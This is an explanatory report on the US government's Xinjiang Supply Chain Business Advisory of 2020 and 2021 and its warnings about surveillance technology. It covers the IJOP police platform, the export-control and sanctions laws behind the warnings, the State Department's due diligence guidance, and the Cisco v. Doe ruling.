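# The Xinjiang Supply Chain Business Advisory of 2020 and 2021 and its warnings on surveillance technology

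## What is the Xinjiang business advisory, and why was it issued?

The Xinjiang Supply Chain Business Advisory is a US government warning to companies, investors, universities and research organizations about the risks of dealing with anyone involved in human rights abuses in Xinjiang. Xinjiang is a region in northwestern China and home to most of the country's Uyghurs, a largely Muslim people who speak a Turkic language. The Departments of State, the Treasury, Commerce and Homeland Security issued the first version, *Xinjiang Supply Chain Business Advisory* (2020), on July 1, 2020. The Department of Labor and the Office of the US Trade Representative joined them in issuing the updated *Xinjiang Supply Chain Business Advisory* (2021), dated July 13, 2021, which is longer and more strongly worded.

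Much of the advisory concerns imports, such as cotton and tomatoes, that may come from forced labor. It also covers the products, money and expertise that go to Xinjiang's police forces and internment camps, and both versions discuss surveillance before labor. In 2020 the agencies described three kinds of exposure: helping to develop surveillance tools for the Chinese government in Xinjiang, relying on labor or goods from the region, and helping to build the camps or nearby factories. In 2021 they expanded the first kind to include investment in surveillance tools. They also added a fourth, supplying US-origin goods, software and technology to those who carry out the surveillance or use the forced labor.

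In response, the agencies ask businesses to carry out human rights due diligence, meaning checks to find, prevent and address harm to people linked to their products, suppliers, customers or investments. They base this advice on the non-binding UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. The 2020 advisory quotes Principle 13, the part most relevant to surveillance. Under this principle, a company should avoid causing harm and try to prevent harm directly linked to its products through its business relationships, even if it has not contributed to that harm. Firms that make microchips or cameras are usually linked to harm in this second way, because someone else carries out the surveillance.

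The advisory also repeatedly uses two terms from export law. The Entity List is the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties to which exporters need a license to send items covered by the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). A dual-use item is a product with both civilian and military or security uses, such as a thermal imaging camera. The advisory's warnings extend beyond such items to ordinary computers and microprocessors.

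### The surveillance system

Both texts describe a network of surveillance systems across Xinjiang, many of them with face recognition, infrared imaging and gait recognition, which identifies people by how they walk. The authorities use these systems to track people's movements and identify whom to detain. They have also collected DNA samples, fingerprints, iris scans and blood types from all residents aged 12 to 65. Some residents gave blood and had their faces scanned at what officials advertised as free health checks, and passport applicants have to give voice samples. The police can search the resulting databases by identity number.

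Chinese officials present all this as counterterrorism, and there had been real violence. Riots in the regional capital, Urumqi, killed nearly 200 people in 2009, most of them members of China's Han majority, and attacks by Uyghurs in several Chinese cities killed dozens more from 2013 onward. The government launched its "Strike Hard" campaign against terrorism in 2014. Mass internment followed in 2017, and the US agencies estimated that more than one million people had been held in camps since March of that year.

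The agencies said one of the main surveillance systems is a mobile app that police use. They did not name it, but their description matches the app that Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* analyzed in 2019. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app in early 2018 and had Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse engineer it to find out what it does. The app connects officers in the field to the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a central policing system that gathers data on people in Xinjiang and flags those it rates as suspicious.

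An officer at a roadside stop or on a home visit types a person's details into an app, from height and blood type to religious and political status. The app files them under the person's national identity number. The central platform combines them with data from cameras, checkpoints and "wifi sniffers", devices that record the unique addresses of nearby phones and computers. When the platform flags something as abnormal, it sends an "investigative mission" to an officer's phone. The officer then questions the person or their relatives, sometimes searches the person's phone, and reports whether the person seems to need further investigation. Officials evaluate the people on the resulting lists for detention.

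Few of the behaviors that trigger this are crimes. They include using a phone registered to somebody else, using more electricity than usual, and leaving one's registered home area without police permission. The app treats 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp. It also lists some peaceful religious acts, such as donating to a mosque. However, Human Rights Watch found that most of the listed behaviors have nothing to do with religion or ethnicity, and concluded that the system collects data on everyone in the region.

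It is less clear how much the platform relies on artificial intelligence. In 2021 the agencies added to their description that the app uses AI to track movements, monitor behavior and identify people for detention. The code Cure53 examined included face recognition for comparing a face with an identity card. But much of the platform seemed to follow simple conditional rules, such as investigating a driver who is not the car's registered owner. Human Rights Watch had no password for the app and never saw the central servers, so there may be more elaborate software behind those rules. James Mulvenon, an intelligence contractor who examined leaked Chinese police documents, believed there was, and described the platform as a machine-learning system that replaces human judgment. The published evidence leaves the question open, and the agencies should have stated their claim less confidently.

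### The figure of 20,000 people in one week

Both texts also state that the police used the app to identify "roughly 20,000 individuals for detention in one week", attributing this to leaked official documents. The source is almost certainly the China Cables, a set of secret Chinese files from 2017 that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published in November 2019. Mulvenon, who specializes in authenticating such files, told the ICIJ that the files matched the official templates in every respect. The Chinese embassy in London called the files "pure fabrication and fake news".

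One of the files, the Xinjiang Autonomous Regional Party Committee's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017), covers the week of June 19 to 25, 2017, in the four prefectures of southern Xinjiang. It reports that the platform flagged 24,412 "suspicious persons". The police placed 706 of them in criminal detention, sent 15,683 to "education and training", the official term for the camps, and put 2,096 under preventive surveillance. They could not detain another 5,508 for the time being. The bulletin mentions people who had moved away, dead people whose documents others were still using, and students and public officials, who were "difficult to handle".

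None of these numbers is 20,000. The people the police actually locked up come to 16,389, about two thirds of those flagged. Adding the 5,508 whom they could not yet detain gives 21,897, and this may be what the agencies had in mind, since such people were in a sense identified for detention. That is a guess, as neither text shows the calculation. (The bulletin has its own loose ends: in the English translation, the counts of flagged people for the four prefectures add up to 200 more than the stated total.)

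The advisory gets the scale about right but is wrong, or at least careless, about the mechanism. The bulletin says the platform produced the names and does not mention the app. It also says local officials were to choose between criminal detention, "education and training", interrogation and lesser controls, based on the tags the platform had attached to each person. A company checking whether its products contributed to this process would have to look beyond a phone app to the cameras, checkpoints, servers and databases behind it.

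Some of those products came from abroad, which is largely why the U.S. government addressed the warning to businesses. The agencies wrote that Chinese surveillance companies earn billions of dollars from government contracts but also draw support from foreign scientists, businesses and investors. Human Rights Watch had given two American examples. Thermo Fisher Scientific, a maker of laboratory equipment, supplied the Xinjiang police with DNA sequencers. A Yale University geneticist shared DNA samples with a researcher at China's Ministry of Public Security, work that helped the ministry identify Uyghurs from their DNA.

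### US measures from 2019 to 2021

The advisory came amid a series of binding measures and makes most sense as a guide to them. *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports, was the first large one. It took effect on October 9, 2019, and listed 28 Chinese entities for their part in repression and high-technology surveillance in Xinjiang. Twenty were public bodies: the regional police authority (the Xinjiang Public Security Bureau), 18 bureaus under it, and a police college. The other eight were companies, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua, the speech recognition firm iFlytek, and the face recognition companies Megvii, SenseTime and Yitu.

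The US Department of Commerce announced nine more listings on May 22, 2020, and they took effect on June 5, so official documents date this step differently. *Commerce Department to Add Nine Chinese Entities Related to Human Rights Abuses* explains that seven companies, including CloudWalk and FiberHome, had enabled surveillance, while a textile company and the Ministry of Public Security's forensic institute had taken part in the abuses.

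Congress also passed the Uyghur Human Rights Policy Act, which the President signed on June 17, 2020, two weeks before the first version of the advisory appeared. The act directs the President to impose sanctions on foreign persons responsible for torture, prolonged detention without charge and similar abuses in Xinjiang.

Eight days later, on July 9, the Treasury imposed Global Magnitsky sanctions on the Xinjiang Public Security Bureau and four current or former officials. These sanctions freeze the property of human rights abusers and bar US persons from dealing with them. One of the four was Zhu Hailun, who told local leaders to step up their checks in a handwritten note at the top of Bulletin No. 14. Unlike the advisory, the US Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Chinese Entity and Officials* names the IJOP. It also repeats press reports that the system looks only for Uyghurs,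 based on their appearance. This appears to conflict with what Human Rights Watch found in the app, although the reports may concern face-recognition cameras, which the group did not test.

On July 22, 2020, Commerce listed 11 more companies, including two subsidiaries of the Chinese genomics company BGI. On January 19, 2021, the last full day of the Trump administration, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo determined that China had committed crimes against humanity in Xinjiang since at least March 2017 and, separately, that it had committed genocide. Antony Blinken, the incoming administration's nominee to succeed Pompeo, agreed at his confirmation hearing the same day, as Axios' *U.S. declares China's actions against Uyghurs "genocide"* (2021) reported.

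The agencies said they updated the advisory because of this finding and growing evidence of forced labor. The 2020 text refers to a "campaign of repression", while the 2021 text opens by stating that China "continues to carry out genocide and crimes against humanity". The 2021 text also warns that businesses that do not leave ventures connected to Xinjiang could run a high risk of breaking US law.

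The US government calls China's actions in Xinjiang genocide, but no international court has endorsed that label. The UN human rights office published an assessment of Xinjiang on August 31, 2022. It found serious human rights violations and concluded that the arbitrary detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims may amount to international crimes, in particular crimes against humanity, but it made no finding of genocide. China rejects the whole account. Its London embassy said in a statement on the China Cables that there are no detention camps, only vocational centers that prevent terrorism and allow trainees to go home regularly. The leaked camp manual, however, requires double-locked dormitory doors and guards to prevent escapes.

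The last step before the 2021 advisory was another round of export restrictions. The US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Adds 34 Entities to the Entity List* links 14 of the 34 to repression and surveillance in Xinjiang. A Reuters report, *U.S. adds 14 Chinese companies, to economic black list over Xinjiang* (Shepardson, 2021), dates the decision to Friday, July 9; the advisory gives July 12, presumably the date the listings took effect. The 14 include Xinjiang Lianhai Chuangzhi, evidently the company that Human Rights Watch, citing procurement notices, had named two years earlier as the supplier of the IJOP.

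### The 2023 addendum and the advisory's present status

The six agencies issued an addendum to the 2021 text on September 26, 2023. The State Department's press statement, *Issuance of an Addendum to the Xinjiang Supply Chain Business Advisory* (Miller, 2023), presents it as a call for attention to continuing genocide and widespread forced labor. The main legal change it covered was the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act (UFLPA), which the United States adopted in December 2021, five months after the 2021 text. The act presumes that goods from Xinjiang or from listed companies are made with forced labor and bars them from the country. Kelley Drye's *U.S. Agencies Release Xinjiang Supply Chain Business Advisory Addendum*, a law firm's summary, describes the addendum as supplemental information about the act. Mayer Brown's *US Department of State Updates Its 2021 Xinjiang Supply Chain Business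 Advisory* (2023) also focuses on importers' duties under the act and under the Tariff Act's older ban on forced labor goods.

There is no public sign that the agencies have revised or withdrawn the advisory since then, and the website of the Treasury's sanctions office carries both texts. It is unclear whether the present administration still endorses everything in them. The US Department of Labor keeps its July 2021 press release on the advisory online, but under a general notice that some releases may not reflect current policies. The government has continued to enforce import restrictions. On August 3, 2026, it added 43 companies in sectors such as aluminum, battery materials, cotton and food to the UFLPA's list, according to Thomson Reuters' *DHS updates UFLPA Entity List* (2026).

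## Which surveillance sales, research and investments does it warn against?

Part II of each text lists dealings that the agencies consider risky but that are not necessarily banned. The 2020 text has four items: goods and their maintenance, joint ventures and research partnerships, services to the camps and the police, and dealings with companies on the Entity List. The 2021 text adds one item on investment and one on the NS-CMIC List, the Treasury's list of Chinese defense and surveillance companies whose publicly traded securities US persons may not buy or sell. Anyone who does these things, or has links to those in Xinjiang who do, may damage their reputation or face action by US authorities, depending on the facts.

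### Goods, parts and maintenance

In 2020 the US Department of State and its partner agencies warned against supplying biometric devices, cameras, computers, "items with surveillance capabilities", microchips, microprocessors and tracking technology. The list ends with maintenance of goods "known to arbitrarily track and control the movements of Uyghurs or others", and the grammar leaves it unclear whether this condition applies only to maintenance or to the whole list. If it applies to the whole list, the warning covers computer sales only when the police already use the products to track people. Otherwise, it covers any computer sale linked to the surveillance.

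The 2021 text removes the ambiguity by making goods known to track Uyghurs only one example of what a company should not service. It also replaces "items with surveillance capabilities" with the narrower "items intended for surveillance". An ordinary phone can record people, for example, but its maker did not intend it for surveillance. The list no longer includes computers, and cameras appear only in its heading.

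Overall, the 2021 wording on goods is much broader than the 2020 wording, despite one narrower phrase. The agencies added equipment for genetic collection and analysis, the parts and materials that go into any of the listed products, and anything that helps make those parts and materials. This would cover companies at least two steps up the supply chain, such as one that sells lenses to a surveillance camera maker and another that sells grinding machines to the lens company.

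### Joint ventures, research and conferences

The agencies warn against joint ventures with Chinese officials and government departments, and with Chinese companies whose intellectual property has helped build surveillance systems used arbitrarily against minorities "or others". They say this may include, for example, giving Chinese officials access to genetic databases or helping the government collect genetic data from people against their will. The Yale geneticist who shared DNA samples with a researcher at the Ministry of Public Security came close to doing this.

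The advisory also warns against face recognition research on minorities. The 2020 text refers to research "related to Chinese minorities" and the 2021 text to research on "minority groups in Xinjiang". Both wordings would cover a project that trained software to recognize Uyghur faces, but probably only the 2020 wording would cover a similar project on Tibetan faces.

The agencies also warn against research partnerships with Chinese face recognition firms "known to be involved with enabling China's surveillance activities". Read literally, the warning covers any joint research with these firms, whatever its subject, including a paper on medical scans.

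The advisory warns conference organizers to be wary of inviting such firms to events where people will discuss technical questions of surveillance. It also warns researchers to be wary of attending events on surveillance and face recognition where such firms play "a leading role", for example as organizers or sponsors. Neither text explains how much sponsorship amounts to a leading role, and a student presenting a paper at a large computer vision conference may not realize that the warning could apply.

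### Services, listed companies and investment

Both versions of the advisory contain the same warning against providing services to internment camps, or training for Xinjiang authorities, police or other Chinese officials that enables arbitrary detention or surveillance based on ethnicity or religion. Training guards for the camps is one example, which the agencies mention separately in their due diligence advice.

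The warnings about listed companies mostly refer to binding rules. The 2021 text states that the Entity List's license requirement applies whether the listed company is the buyer, an intermediary or the end user. It counts 59 entities on the NS-CMIC List.

The 2021 item on investment covers financial support for Chinese companies that contribute to the surveillance network, "including by venture capital and private equity firms". The 2020 advisory had the words "Financial Support" in a heading but no text about it. The new item covers investments that the Treasury's ban does not, because the ban applies only to publicly traded securities and venture capital funds mostly buy shares in private companies. The agencies also suggested that foreign businesses wanting to buy or invest in American ones assess their own ties to companies linked to abuses in Xinjiang.

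### How the warnings changed between 2020 and 2021

| Subject | 2020 text | 2021 text |
|---|---|---|
| Types of exposure | Three | Four, with the supply of US-origin goods, software and technology added |
| Link to those involved | "Directly linked" | Linked "directly or indirectly" |
| General surveillance goods | "Items with surveillance capabilities" | "Items intended for surveillance" |
| Genetics | Access to databases; help with involuntary collection | The same, plus items used for genetic collection and analysis |
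| Inputs | Not mentioned in Part II | Inputs to surveillance products, and goods that support the production of inputs |
| Investment | Two words in a heading | A separate item that names venture capital and private equity |
| End-user check | Whether goods "are being used" for abuses | Whether they "are being, or can be, used" for abuses |
| Overall warning | Be aware of the risks | Those who do not exit "could run a high risk of violating U.S. law" |

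The change from "directly linked" to "directly or indirectly" is hard to interpret. Under the UN Guiding Principles, a company can be directly linked to harm through any entity in its value chain, including one several steps away, and the agencies cited this definition in a footnote in 2020. If distant suppliers and customers already count as direct links, it is unclear what "indirectly" adds. The agencies did not define an indirect link, and the UN standard on which they base their advice has no such category.

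After warning firms to exit, the agencies listed four legal risks: benefiting from forced labor, dealing with sanctioned persons, breaking export controls and importing goods made with forced labor. Only sanctions and export controls are directly relevant to a firm that sells surveillance equipment, so the warning is less precise than it sounds.

### What the agencies ask of sellers and investors

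In both texts the agencies ask businesses to examine the end users of their products, technology, research and services, to make it less likely that these support the camps, "the broader surveillance apparatus of the PRC government", companies that use forced labor, or abuses such as the forced collection of biometric data. The phrase about the broader apparatus contains no reference to Xinjiang. The agencies added "or can be" in 2021, so businesses are also asked to consider what a customer might do, and almost any server or camera can support surveillance.

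The advisories ask investors who already have money in such companies to consider "responsible divestment", but do not define the term. The standards they cite give some guidance on when to end a business relationship. Ropes & Gray (2020), a law firm, lists the factors: how much leverage the business has over the other party, how important the relationship is to the business, how severe the abuse is, and whether leaving would itself harm people. These factors probably favor selling for a fund with a small stake in a camera company, but they do not cover how quickly to sell or to whom.

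In 2020, the agencies wrote that US authorities might treat well-documented due diligence as a mitigating factor if a business broke the law inadvertently. The due diligence chapter of the 2021 text contains no such sentence. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* (2021) warns that a company that investigates its ties to Xinjiang creates records that regulators may later request. The law firm therefore advised companies to involve their lawyers, so that attorney-client privilege would protect as much of the material as possible. This is sensible advice for a client, but it is hard to reconcile with the openness that human rights due diligence is supposed to involve.

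### The State Department's guidance of September 30, 2020

The 2021 text refers exporters to State Department guidance on applying the UN Guiding Principles when selling products with surveillance capabilities to foreign governments. The department issued the guidance on September 30, 2020, three months after the first version of the advisory. It had published a draft a year earlier. Hogan Lovells (2019), another law firm, noted that the draft did not single out any government, but the 2021 text connects the guidance to Xinjiang.

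The guidance covers products and services that a buyer can use to detect, monitor, intercept, collect or retain sensitive data about people, whether or not the seller approves of that use. According to Ropes & Gray, the examples include sensors, biometric identification, data analytics and recording devices. The buyer may be a foreign government or a private body with close ties to one. The US Department of State's *Draft U.S. Government Guidance for the Export of Hardware, Software and Technology* (2019) had a longer list that included computer vision chips, body-worn cameras, gait analysis software and rapid DNA testing. But it defined surveillance as collecting information sent or generated over communications networks, which does not fit DNA testing well. The final definition is a better fit for the technology used in Xinjiang.

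The eight steps are as follows:

1. Review whether buyers could misuse the product.
2. Review the human rights record of the government agency that will use it.
3. Review whether that government's laws on surveillance, privacy and expression are consistent with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.
4. Review everyone else involved, including distributors and resellers.
5. Adapt the product to make misuse harder, for example by removing functions or limiting updates.
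6. Before the sale, put safeguards in the contract and set up a way to report misuse.
7. After the sale, keep checking the customer and investigate complaints.
8. Report publicly on all this at least once a year.

The first four steps come with red flags, including reports that others have misused a similar product, arbitrary detention of minorities, a lack of independent courts, state control of telecommunications networks, and signs that the stated end user is not the only one. According to Herbert Smith Freehills, a company that finds a red flag should consider how far steps five to seven can reduce the risk before deciding whether to go ahead with the sale. In *US State Department issues guidance on implementing UN Guiding Principles for transactions* (2020), the US Department of State asks businesses to reconsider when they find a risk that the end user "will likely misuse" the product.

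The suggested contract terms would limit how the customer may use the product and who may analyze, store and share the data. The seller would keep the right to refuse updates and training, or end the contract, if it found evidence of misuse "in its sole discretion". Where possible, the seller should provide access through the cloud instead of installing software on the customer's premises, and issue license keys that expire. Resellers should have to do their own due diligence. If the seller receives a credible and significant complaint, it should disable the product remotely or limit upgrades and support until it has investigated.

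These safeguards suit a company that sells cloud software much better than a chip maker, which usually cannot switch off a processor after selling it to a distributor, although the guidance does allow for such technical limits. The complaints system has a more serious problem in Xinjiang because it relies on someone noticing the misuse and reporting it to the company, perhaps through a form on its website. Few victims could do that safely in a region where the police treat even using WhatsApp as suspicious.

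### How clear is the advice?

Almost every red flag in the guidance applies to a company that sells face recognition software to the Xinjiang police, so the advice is clear enough in that case. It is much less clear in the more common case of a company that sells ordinary components to a distributor in eastern China.

The guidance is difficult to apply partly because it sets no technical thresholds, such as a level of accuracy or image resolution below which a seller need not worry. It instead lists questions about whether a product can collect sensitive data without modification, whether it is a critical component of something that can, and whether it is widely available from other suppliers. These questions are reasonable, but two careful companies could give the same answers and still reach different decisions. ArentFox Schiff's *US State Department Seeks Feedback on Amorphous Human Rights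 Due Diligence* made this complaint about the 2019 draft in its title. The technology policy think tank ITIF (2019) supported voluntary guidance but feared that the draft could needlessly restrict exports and harm American jobs and technological leadership.

Checking the end user is harder still. In both texts, the agencies explain why audits fail in Xinjiang. Auditors have reportedly been detained, threatened, harassed or stopped at the airport. They may have to use a government translator who misinforms them or does not speak the workers' language. Workers under constant surveillance cannot speak freely. In 2021 the agencies added that several audit companies refuse to work in the region, and concluded that third-party audits alone are not sufficient due diligence.

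All of this concerns labor audits, whereas an exporter needs to know who is using its equipment and for what. The agencies recognized that exporters also face obstacles. In 2020 they wrote that businesses were unlikely to get the necessary access to their suppliers in Xinjiang, and in 2021 they changed this to "suppliers or customers". They proposed sharing information through industry groups and learning to do research in Chinese. Human Rights Watch, for example, used procurement notices to identify the supplier of the IJOP. Such research can show that a customer works for the Xinjiang police, but it will rarely show where a particular batch of chips ended up.

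Steptoe, a law firm that analyzed the 2020 text, warned that enforcement agencies might judge a company's checks in hindsight. It suggested a program in which companies would submit their procedures for the government to test and verify, as importers already do under a customs security scheme. It did not expect the government to agree, so it recommended independent audits of the procedures instead. These audits would not require visits to Xinjiang, but they can only show that a company asked the right questions.

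There is still a good case for the guidance's breadth, because the surveillance system in Xinjiang consists largely of ordinary cameras, servers, phones and databases. A technical threshold would miss much of it, and suppliers could design products to fall just below it. As Ropes & Gray points out, the guidance is most useful for sales that need no export license, where no official would otherwise ask about human rights. It also lets companies weigh each recommendation according to the product, the country and the end user. The digital rights group EFF (2019) called the draft "an excellent template" for companies considering sales to foreign governments.

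This argument is strongest for the guidance alone. The guidance is voluntary, and a company risks little if it draws the line in the wrong place. The argument is weaker for the 2021 text, where the agencies combined equally broad language with a threat of legal consequences. They could have kept the language broad and still explained what they meant by an indirect link, or given an example of an adequate check on a distributor. BIS (2023), the Commerce Department's export control bureau, still referred exporters to the guidance in its answers to their questions about human rights.

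## Does the advisory have legal force?

The advisory has no legal force. In the first footnote of both texts, the agencies state that it is "explanatory only and does not have the force of law". They also say they do not intend it to impose requirements, change existing law or draw conclusions about particular businesses. A company cannot violate the advisory itself, only the laws it cites, and these cover much less than its list of risky dealings. The footnote also qualifies the 2021 warning that firms that do not leave could run "a high risk of violating U.S. law". The risk depends on what a firm buys or sells and who the other party is, and the agencies did not assess it for any particular firm.

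### The laws behind the warnings

Four sets of rules matter most.

| Law | What it forbids | Whom it binds | State of knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Exporting, re-exporting or transferring items covered by the EAR without a license when a listed party takes part in the deal | Anyone who handles such an item, in any country | None for a civil penalty; willfulness for a crime |
| Global Magnitsky sanctions | Nearly all dealings that involve a sanctioned person's property | US persons, and anyone acting within or through the United States | None for a civil penalty; willfulness for a crime |
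| NS-CMIC List (59 entities in July 2021) | Buying or selling the listed companies' publicly traded securities, or products designed to give exposure to them | US persons | None for a civil penalty; willfulness for a crime |
| Trafficking Victims Protection Act | Knowingly benefiting from a venture that uses forced labor | Anyone present in the United States, whatever their nationality | Knowledge or reckless disregard of the forced labor for a crime; a lower standard for civil suits |

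For an export violation, the Commerce Department can impose a civil penalty of $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For a violation involving either of its lists, the Treasury can impose a civil penalty of $250,000 or twice the value, whichever is greater. Both departments raise the fixed amounts for inflation. A willful violation of any of these three sets of rules can bring a fine of up to $1 million and 20 years in prison.

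The Treasury can also use Global Magnitsky sanctions against suppliers. The 2021 advisory explains that the Treasury may sanction anyone who provides "financial, material, or technological support" to a person already under these sanctions. A European company that equips the Xinjiang Public Security Bureau therefore risks having its US assets frozen, even if no part of the sale involves the United States. This is probably the closest that US law comes to penalizing help with surveillance as such. But the Treasury decides whether to use this power, and suppliers cannot easily predict when it will.

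The Trafficking Victims Protection Act covers forced labor, not surveillance. A company convicted under it can face a fine of up to $500,000, and its executives up to 20 years in prison. A camera supplier might conceivably be liable under the act if it equipped a camp factory and shared in its profits. The case would be much weaker if the supplier were only paid for the cameras, because the act requires participation in the venture.

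### A server and some shares

An American company could sell a basic server to most Chinese businesses without an export license if the server fell into EAR99, the class for ordinary items. To sell the same server to the Xinjiang Public Security Bureau, it would need a license from Commerce, because the bureau's entry on the Entity List covers all items subject to the EAR. Commerce's policy is to presume denial for nearly all goods going to the bureau. The company would also need permission from the Treasury, because the bureau is under Global Magnitsky sanctions.

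A German reseller of the same server would also need the Commerce license, because the EAR apply to the item regardless of who sells it. The Treasury's prohibition generally binds only U.S. persons, so it would not apply directly to the German company unless the deal ran through the United States, for instance through an American bank.

The American company might instead sell to a distributor in eastern China that is not on any list and that supplies the bureau. If the order names the bureau as the end user, the company needs the same permissions as before. If the distributor buys for general stock and nothing indicates that the server is going to Xinjiang, the company needs no license for its own sale. The distributor would need a license to supply the server to the bureau, but Commerce has little power over a Chinese distributor beyond adding it to the Entity List.

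Most difficult cases fall between these two. For example, the distributor's website may advertise police contracts, or the distributor may want the servers delivered to Urumqi. The EAR define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability, and officials may infer this from a person's willful avoidance of the facts, so a seller can't protect itself by deliberately asking no questions. If it asks, checks the answer and is told a convincing lie, it is probably safe, at least from criminal charges. The advisory goes further by recommending that the seller consider whether the server *can* be used for surveillance, and the seller could only answer yes.

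The line between law and warning is clearer for investors. President Biden's order of June 2021 put the camera maker Hikvision on the NS-CMIC List, so Americans may not buy its shares, directly or through a fund designed to give exposure to them. The order does not stop anyone from selling goods to Hikvision; the Entity List restricts those sales, but only for items under the EAR. An American may legally buy publicly traded shares in a rival camera maker that is on no list, even knowing that it supplies the Xinjiang police. That investor faces only the advisory's warning and the risk that the Treasury will list the company later.

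### What the advisory can prove

A prosecutor bringing a case under one of these laws could still use the advisory as evidence that a company knew the risk, without treating it as law. The agencies addressed the advisory to businesses, described the surveillance system and listed the kinds of product that support it. After July 2020, an exporter of face recognition equipment would have trouble arguing that no one had foreseen that the Xinjiang police might misuse it.

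But this proves only general knowledge, and export cases usually depend on what the seller knew about a particular customer. A company could know that the police in Xinjiang buy servers without knowing that a distributor in Shanghai will sell them a particular one. The advisory would be more useful to a prosecutor alongside specific evidence, such as an email about the end user or a procurement notice in the company's files. A defendant could also point to the footnote, in which the agencies decline to draw legal conclusions about "specific fact scenarios".

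The argument is stronger in civil suits over forced labor, where the two advisories contradict each other on the standard for liability. The 2020 advisory says victims could sue a company that benefited from a venture it knew or "should have known" was engaged in forced labor. The 2021 advisory replaces this with "knew or recklessly disregarded". The 2020 wording is correct, because the civil statute (18 U.S.C. § 1595) uses "knew or should have known". The agencies seem to have copied the criminal standard into the civil passage by mistake.

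Recklessness means ignoring a risk, while a company "should have known" what a reasonably careful one would have found out. A public warning from six agencies is good evidence of what a careful company would have found out. The 2021 text lists warning signs of forced labor and industries in which it has reportedly occurred, including electronics assembly, so a buyer of camera parts could face the argument that it should have known. A buyer that relied on the 2021 text to understand the civil standard would underestimate its legal exposure.

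In 2021 the agencies dropped the sentence on due diligence as a mitigating factor, but this probably changes little in practice, at least for exports and sanctions. Commerce and the Treasury have both published enforcement guidelines that count a good compliance program in a company's favor, and these apply whether or not the advisory mentions them. The agencies gave no reason for dropping the sentence, though they may have thought it too reassuring beside a warning to leave.

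### Cisco v. Doe

All of these laws except the Trafficking Victims Protection Act rely on the government to enforce them. People whom the police tracked down with American equipment have also tried to sue the suppliers, but the U.S. Supreme Court ended the main way to do so in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026). The case did not concern Xinjiang. The plaintiffs were practitioners of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the Chinese government banned in 1999, and relatives of practitioners who had disappeared. They sued Cisco, an American maker of networking equipment, and two of its executives in 2011.

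The plaintiffs alleged that Cisco won contracts to help build the Golden Shield, a nationwide system that identified Falun Gong practitioners from their internet activity. According to the complaint, the company's brochures at Chinese trade shows advertised its technology as useful for the *douzheng*, or violent struggle, against the movement. Engineers in San Jose allegedly maintained and expanded the system, and Cisco allegedly later added video surveillance that worked with face recognition. The plaintiffs said officials had used the information to find them and to threaten their families while torturing them. No court has tried these allegations, because the parties spent 15 years arguing over whether the suit could go ahead.

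The plaintiffs relied mainly on the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, which lets federal courts hear claims by foreigners for wrongs "committed in violation of the law of nations". The statute does not say who may sue for what. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the Supreme Court left judges a narrow power to recognize new kinds of claim. The Court took that power away on June 23, 2026, by six votes to three. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the majority that creating a right to sue is a job for Congress, and that such cases always risk interfering with foreign policy. Without a claim for the violation itself, plaintiffs cannot sue anyone for aiding and abetting it.

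The Court also rejected a claim against the two executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991, which allows suits against individuals who subject someone to torture. It held that the act does not cover people who only assist in torture. The vote on this claim was effectively eight to one, since Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed with the result.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent is persuasive on foreign policy. She pointed out that Congress and several administrations had already condemned the persecution of Falun Gong, and that China had not objected to the suit, although it had objected to an earlier one. The US government has also publicly accused China of genocide in Xinjiang, so a suit against an American camera supplier would hardly strain relations further. The majority answered that judges should not decide this, and its rule applies however strained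 relations already are. The government supported Cisco in the case, five years after its agencies had warned companies that similar sales carried legal risk.

Such cases were already difficult because the Court had barred suits against foreign corporations in 2018 and held in 2021 that general corporate activity in the United States was not enough for the statute to cover abuses abroad. White & Case's *U.S. Supreme Court closes the door on aiding-and-abetting liability* (2026) explains that plaintiffs can now sue under the statute only over the three offenses that Congress probably had in mind in 1789: piracy, violating safe conducts and infringing the rights of ambassadors. None of them resembles selling surveillance equipment. The law firm also expects fewer settlements, which had been more common than court victories. The ruling does not cover claims under state law or in foreign courts,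 and Congress could still create a right to sue.

The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which had filed a brief supporting Cisco, stressed that the company sold its products lawfully under Commerce regulations. A sale can comply with export rules and still help someone commit a crime, so this does not settle whether Cisco was complicit in torture. But after this decision, an American supplier's main risk in court is breaking the export rules.

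### Export and investment rules since the advisory

On October 6, 2020, Commerce announced that it would consider human rights in nearly all license applications. Officials assess whether the buyer could use an item for censorship, surveillance, detention or excessive force. The policy's weakness is that it applies only when someone seeks a license. If a seller ships an EAR99 server to an unlisted distributor and nothing suggests a barred end user, the seller doesn't apply, so officials don't review the sale.

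In July 2024 the Commerce Department proposed export controls on certain face recognition systems and new restrictions on sales to foreign security services. Under these rules, officials would have reviewed more surveillance sales without having to list each customer. The department had not finalized the proposal when the administration changed in January 2025.

Another attempt to close gaps did take effect. On September 29, 2025, Commerce began applying the Entity List to any company at least 50 percent owned by one or more listed entities. The Treasury already had such a rule for Global Magnitsky sanctions, but under the Entity List exporters had been able to sell to an unlisted subsidiary as long as the listed parent was not a party to the deal. The new rule lasted six weeks. According to International Trade Insights (2025), the administration agreed to suspend it for a year as part of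 a trade deal with China. The suspension notice in the Federal Register (2025) estimates that this would reduce license applications by 245, a figure that leaves out sales companies would have abandoned without applying.

The suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends it through January 10, 2027. For now, a subsidiary of a listed camera company can buy ordinary American servers without a license, as long as neither the subsidiary nor anyone it is buying for is listed.

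The most recent controls cover computing power. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licenses for advanced computing items used in data centers that provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The rule could make it harder for a surveillance company to train large models on rented chips abroad, but it would not restrict the cheaper equipment that most of the Xinjiang system runs on.

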